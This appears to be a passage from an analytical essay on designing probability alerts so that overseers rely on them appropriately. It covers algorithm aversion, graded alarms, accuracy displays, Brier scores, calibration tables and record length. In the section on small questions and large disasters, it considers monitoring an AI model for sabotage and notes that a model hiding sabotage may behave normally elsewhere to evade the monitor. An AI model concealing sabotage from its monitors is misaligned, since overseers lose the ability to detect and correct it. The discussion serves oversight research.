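Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23. If that is in standard deviations and responses follow a bell curve, the typical person who received one of these treatments was more receptive than about 59% of people who did not. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55, or about 71% under the same assumptions. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two approaches: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing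 the task in more objective terms.

I would be wary of both for alerts.

Neither design shows the overseer whether the stated probabilities are accurate, so either could increase the use of a bad system as easily as a good one. Popularity with users is also a poor guide to a system's quality, because nurses who have seen no problem follow 17 of 20 alerts may report that a perfectly calibrated system is useless.

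*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. It points out that people who accept everything an accurate system recommends are merely complying. But judging reliance by whether the advice proved correct doesn't suit calibrated alerts. If a precaution is worth taking at a 15% risk, an overseer who takes it will seem to have accepted incorrect advice 85% of the time, so the best possible response to the 500 alerts in the running example would be counted as over-reliance in 425 cases. A better test is whether the overseer acted when the true risk was high enough to justify the precaution and held back when it wasn't.

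### Red, amber and yellow

An on-off alarm does not show whether a risk is 15% or 90%. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms in 1988. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested them on 44 students in the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues used to study false alarms. Every version of the system raised 68 alerts about 100 containers, and 43% of the alerts were true. The versions differed only in how finely they sorted the alerts. Participants practised first and then learned how often each kind of alert was true.

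| Version | Alert | Share true | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly.

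An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey had a similar result. People responded to about 70% of alarms from a one-level system. With a two-level system, they responded to 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings, or 47% of all alerts. Grading alerts can therefore lead people to respond to fewer of them overall while focusing on the most likely dangers.

Wiczorek and Manzey also suggested that grading might protect a system's reputation. A yellow light means only that something might be wrong, so people may not count it as an error if nothing is wrong. People still responded almost perfectly to red alarms despite the many false yellow warnings, which fits this idea.

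The bottom row of the table is worrying for a 15% alert, because participants ignored 33 of 34 alerts that were true 18% of the time. The scoring made this sensible, as in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, but if the cost-loss ratio had been 0.1, they should have answered all 34. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that people treated yellow as if it were green, which would turn the graded alarm back into a simple one with a higher threshold.

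Designers can tie the colours to actions. If a risk of 10% justifies looking at the patient and a risk of 50% justifies calling a doctor, yellow could begin at 10% and show the words "look at the patient". The best format in the salting experiments also gave advice, alongside a probability rather than a grade.

### Telling people how accurate a source is

*The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, *Decision Analysis*, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with a person's judgment. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Showing explicit accuracy figures increased the use of advice from all three sources, and participants used the more accurate sources more. If the same holds for alerts, showing overseers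 a record of the alerts' accuracy may influence them more than adding a doctor's signature.

Showing a system's track record beside that of an alternative may help. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments on when people rely on a decision aid and found that accuracy comparisons promoted its use. Such comparisons also address the mistake of judging an algorithm against perfection rather than against the alternative.

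According to the review of earlier work in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), telling people that a system is accurate can increase their reliance on it up to a point, but less than seeing it make correct recommendations does. When alerts are correct only 15% of the time, overseers mostly see false alarms. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs, reading the AI's accuracy made little difference.

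The choice of which statistic to report also matters. In the example of 10,000 cases, a designer could truthfully tell overseers that 15% of alerts come true, that the system catches three in four harms, or that it is right 95.5% of the time. The last statistic sounds best but is the least useful, because a system that never raised an alert would be right more often.

Good performance figures can also produce too much trust. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) describe cancer-prediction tools that clinicians trust because the tools were validated on large international datasets. With another medical tool, the researchers saw clinicians trust predictions that the researchers knew were wrong. These are their own observations, not an experiment. Still, an overseer who has read one impressive number may stop asking whether it applies to the case at hand.

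People don't reliably correct such trust by watching outcomes. In the three studies in *Unrealistic optimism in advice taking*, participants watched advisers predict a stock's performance with accuracy above, at or below chance. Despite repeated feedback, participants overrated the advisers and bet on them more than their records warranted. Their choices fit well with a model in which people start out optimistic and learn more from outcomes that match their expectations. People might therefore judge a system more accurately from a summary of its record than from memory, whether the system is good or bad.

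### Asking the overseer first

Designers also have to decide whether to show the system's estimate before or after the overseer has formed an opinion. In the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants who saw the model's forecast for each student gave final forecasts that differed from it by 8 percentiles on average. Participants who had to choose between relying entirely on the model and not using it made their own forecasts without seeing the model's, and these differed by 19 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people anchor on a forecast they see first. Anchoring helps when the forecast is good. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support altered their judgments.

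An algorithm's advice can still improve decisions when people make their own judgment first. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, family doctors decided whether to refer patients, saw an algorithm's estimate of the cancer risk and decided again. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68%, an increase of 165 out of 3,140 decisions. Part of the gain may have come from thinking about each case twice. Still, the study tested professionals using probability estimates for a serious illness, and it measured their decisions rather than their attitudes.

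### Scoring 500 alerts

A track record for probabilities needs a different kind of score from a count of hits. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where o is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Over a long record, forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they really believe, so the score doesn't reward exaggeration.

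A calibration table shows the forecasts and outcomes behind the score. The table below covers the 500 alerted cases in the running example and assumes that nobody took precautions, so the outcomes are visible. It compares the system with an imaginary colleague who judged the same cases and a forecaster who gives every case the base rate of 1%.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Cases | Harms expected | Harms that occurred |
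|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 12% | 200 | 24 | 22 |
| System | 15% | 200 | 30 | 31 |
| System | 21% | 100 | 21 | 22 |
| Colleague | 5% | 400 | 20 | 50 |
| Colleague | 30% | 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Base rate | 1% | 500 | 5 | 75 |

The system's expected and actual harms agree closely. The colleague said 5% but should have said 12.5%. To see how much this difference matters, suppose an overseer follows each forecaster in turn and takes a precaution whenever the stated probability is above 10%.

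| Forecaster | Brier score | Total cost if a precaution costs 1 and a harm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| System | 0.126 | 500 |
| Colleague | 0.130 | 600 |
| Base rate | 0.147 | 750 |

The scores look almost the same, but the costs don't. Most of each score reflects how unpredictable the cases are, which no forecaster can help. One can separate the parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + r(1 − r).

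Here r is the share of cases that end in harm, so the last term is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275, for everyone. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed rate in each group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's observed rate and r.

The system's calibration error is 0.0001 and its discrimination is 0.0016, compared with 0.0050 and 0.0025 for the colleague. So the colleague is a little better at sorting these cases and scores worse only because of understating the risk. A manager couldn't learn this from the Brier score alone, but with the calibration table could read the colleague's "5%" as "12.5%", act on those cases too and bring the cost down to 500.

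The comparison favors the system because it covers only the cases the system picked out. Across all 10,000 cases, the base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score is even less informative there: 0.0100 for someone who always answers 0%, 0.0099 for the base rate and about 0.0088 for the system. When harm is this rare, all three score close to perfect, so a developer's advertised Brier score of 0.01 is almost no evidence that its system is good. A hospital should publish the calibration table and the saving, along with the same figures for whoever would decide without the system.

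### How long the record must be

Bayes' rule shows how many alerts it takes to tell a good system from a poor one. If harm really follows a share p of the alerts, and a rival account says the share is q, each alert adds on average

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of p. Someone who begins with even odds and wants odds of 20 to 1 needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. For 15% against 1%, each alert adds 0.277, so it takes about 11.

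| True rate of harm | Rival account | Alerts needed on average | Harms among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% | 11 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 5% | 43 | 6.4 |
| 15% | 10% | 245 | 37 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 213 | 2.1 |

A fairly short record can thus show that alerts carry real information. Showing that an alert's stated 15% probability is really 15% and not 10% takes more than 20 times as long, or 20 years at one alert a month. An overseer whose threshold for acting is 10% doesn't need to make that distinction, because at 10% acting on the alert and ignoring it are equally good choices. It is more useful to distinguish 15% from 5%, because acting at 5% would be a mistake, and that takes about 43 alerts.

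These are averages, and individual records vary a good deal. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, the system doesn't change, and people can tell what would have happened without a precaution. One way to meet the last condition is to record the system's probabilities for a while without showing them to staff. This is acceptable only if patients still get the care they would have had without the system.

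### Small questions and large disasters

The bottom row of the table applies to catastrophes. A source that can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk is very valuable if the loss is large enough. But it would take about 213 such warnings to establish that it can, and two of them would be followed by a catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to wait for that record.

Trust has to come from a track record on smaller questions that resolve often. A system that monitors an AI model for sabotage could also forecast whether the model's next code change will fail its tests, whether the model will try to open a file it has no permission to read, or whether a reviewer will judge a flagged action harmful. At 20 questions a week, collecting 245 answers would take about three months. Some of the questions should be about unlikely events, since good calibration between 20% and 80% is little evidence of whether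 events forecast at 1% happen one time in 100 or one time in 1,000.

The objection is that skill on small questions may not carry over to a catastrophe, which may lack the precedents that small questions have. A model that is trying to hide sabotage may also behave normally on everything else.

An overseer can include this doubt in the decision. Suppose the system has proved calibrated on the small questions, and the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is also calibrated on serious harms. If it isn't, the alert is uninformative and the risk stays at the base rate of 1%. A 15% alert then implies a risk of 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 1%, or 8%. If the threshold for acting is 10%, the overseer should act only once confidence in the transfer reaches about 64%. But if the harm would be 100 times as bad as the precaution, the threshold is 1%, and 8% is well above it. Doubts about transfer therefore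 matter least when the stakes are highest, provided that the precaution remains a small burden and does little damage to others.

### What the builders of forecasting bots worry about

*Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 prizewinning builders of forecasting bots. Earlier research on uncertainty has mostly studied how to display it to an audience, but these builders were more concerned about their own uncertainty over how good their bots were. The interview questions were mainly about building and testing, so this doesn't show that the builders find it easy to present uncertainty to an audience.

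One builder tested a bot on 17 questions and called the results "incredibly noisy". Another used 30 to 100 questions and still found the results "really noisy", as the calculation above would suggest. At about $1 a question, a rigorous test cost the second builder around $100, which is a lot compared with the prizes but trivial for a hospital or an AI company.

Old questions are an easy source of known answers, but a bot may find out what happened. One builder restricted a bot to archived articles, then discovered that someone had edited one after the event, which gave the bot a hint. Faults can also go unnoticed, as when another builder's software sometimes damaged the instructions to the language models. The models still produced forecasts that didn't look broken but were probably much worse.

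These accounts suggest that a track record shown to overseers should include only forecasts the system made before the outcome, and should give the number of cases. The record should also restart when developers change the system substantially, because a change that fixes one problem can cause another. A system that is updated often may then never reach the 43 alerts it needs, which is another reason to collect answers to small questions quickly.

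### The designs compared

The last column of the table is a judgment based on how each design works, since few of the experiments measured over-reliance directly.

| Design | Evidence | Effect | Risk of over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adjustments to a forecast | *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*; Bohlen and colleagues | 21 to 44 percentage points more people chose the model; forecasts improved | Moderate: Sele and Chugunova found fewer corrections of the worst advice |
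| Graphs of the model's logic | Bohlen and colleagues | No significant change in choices or accuracy | Unclear |
| Changes to the setting in which people meet the algorithm | Capogrosso and colleagues | Aversion fell by 0.55 on average | High: could promote a bad system equally well |
| Graded alarms | Wiczorek and colleagues | Fewer needless responses; no significant change in misses | Low: the greater danger is that people ignore the lowest grade |
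| Stated accuracy | Cillo and colleagues | More use of advice, especially from accurate sources | Moderate: people may trust the figure beyond the cases it covers |
| A record beside a rival's | Liang and colleagues | Comparisons promoted use of the aid | Low if both are judged on the same, fairly chosen cases |
| A risk estimate after the doctor's own decision | *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* | Appropriate referrals rose from 63% to 68% | Fairly low: the doctor has already formed an opinion |
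| Calibration table with costs | The calculations above, not an experiment | Shows whether stated probabilities hold and what acting on them saves | Moderate: skill on common events may not carry over to rare ones |
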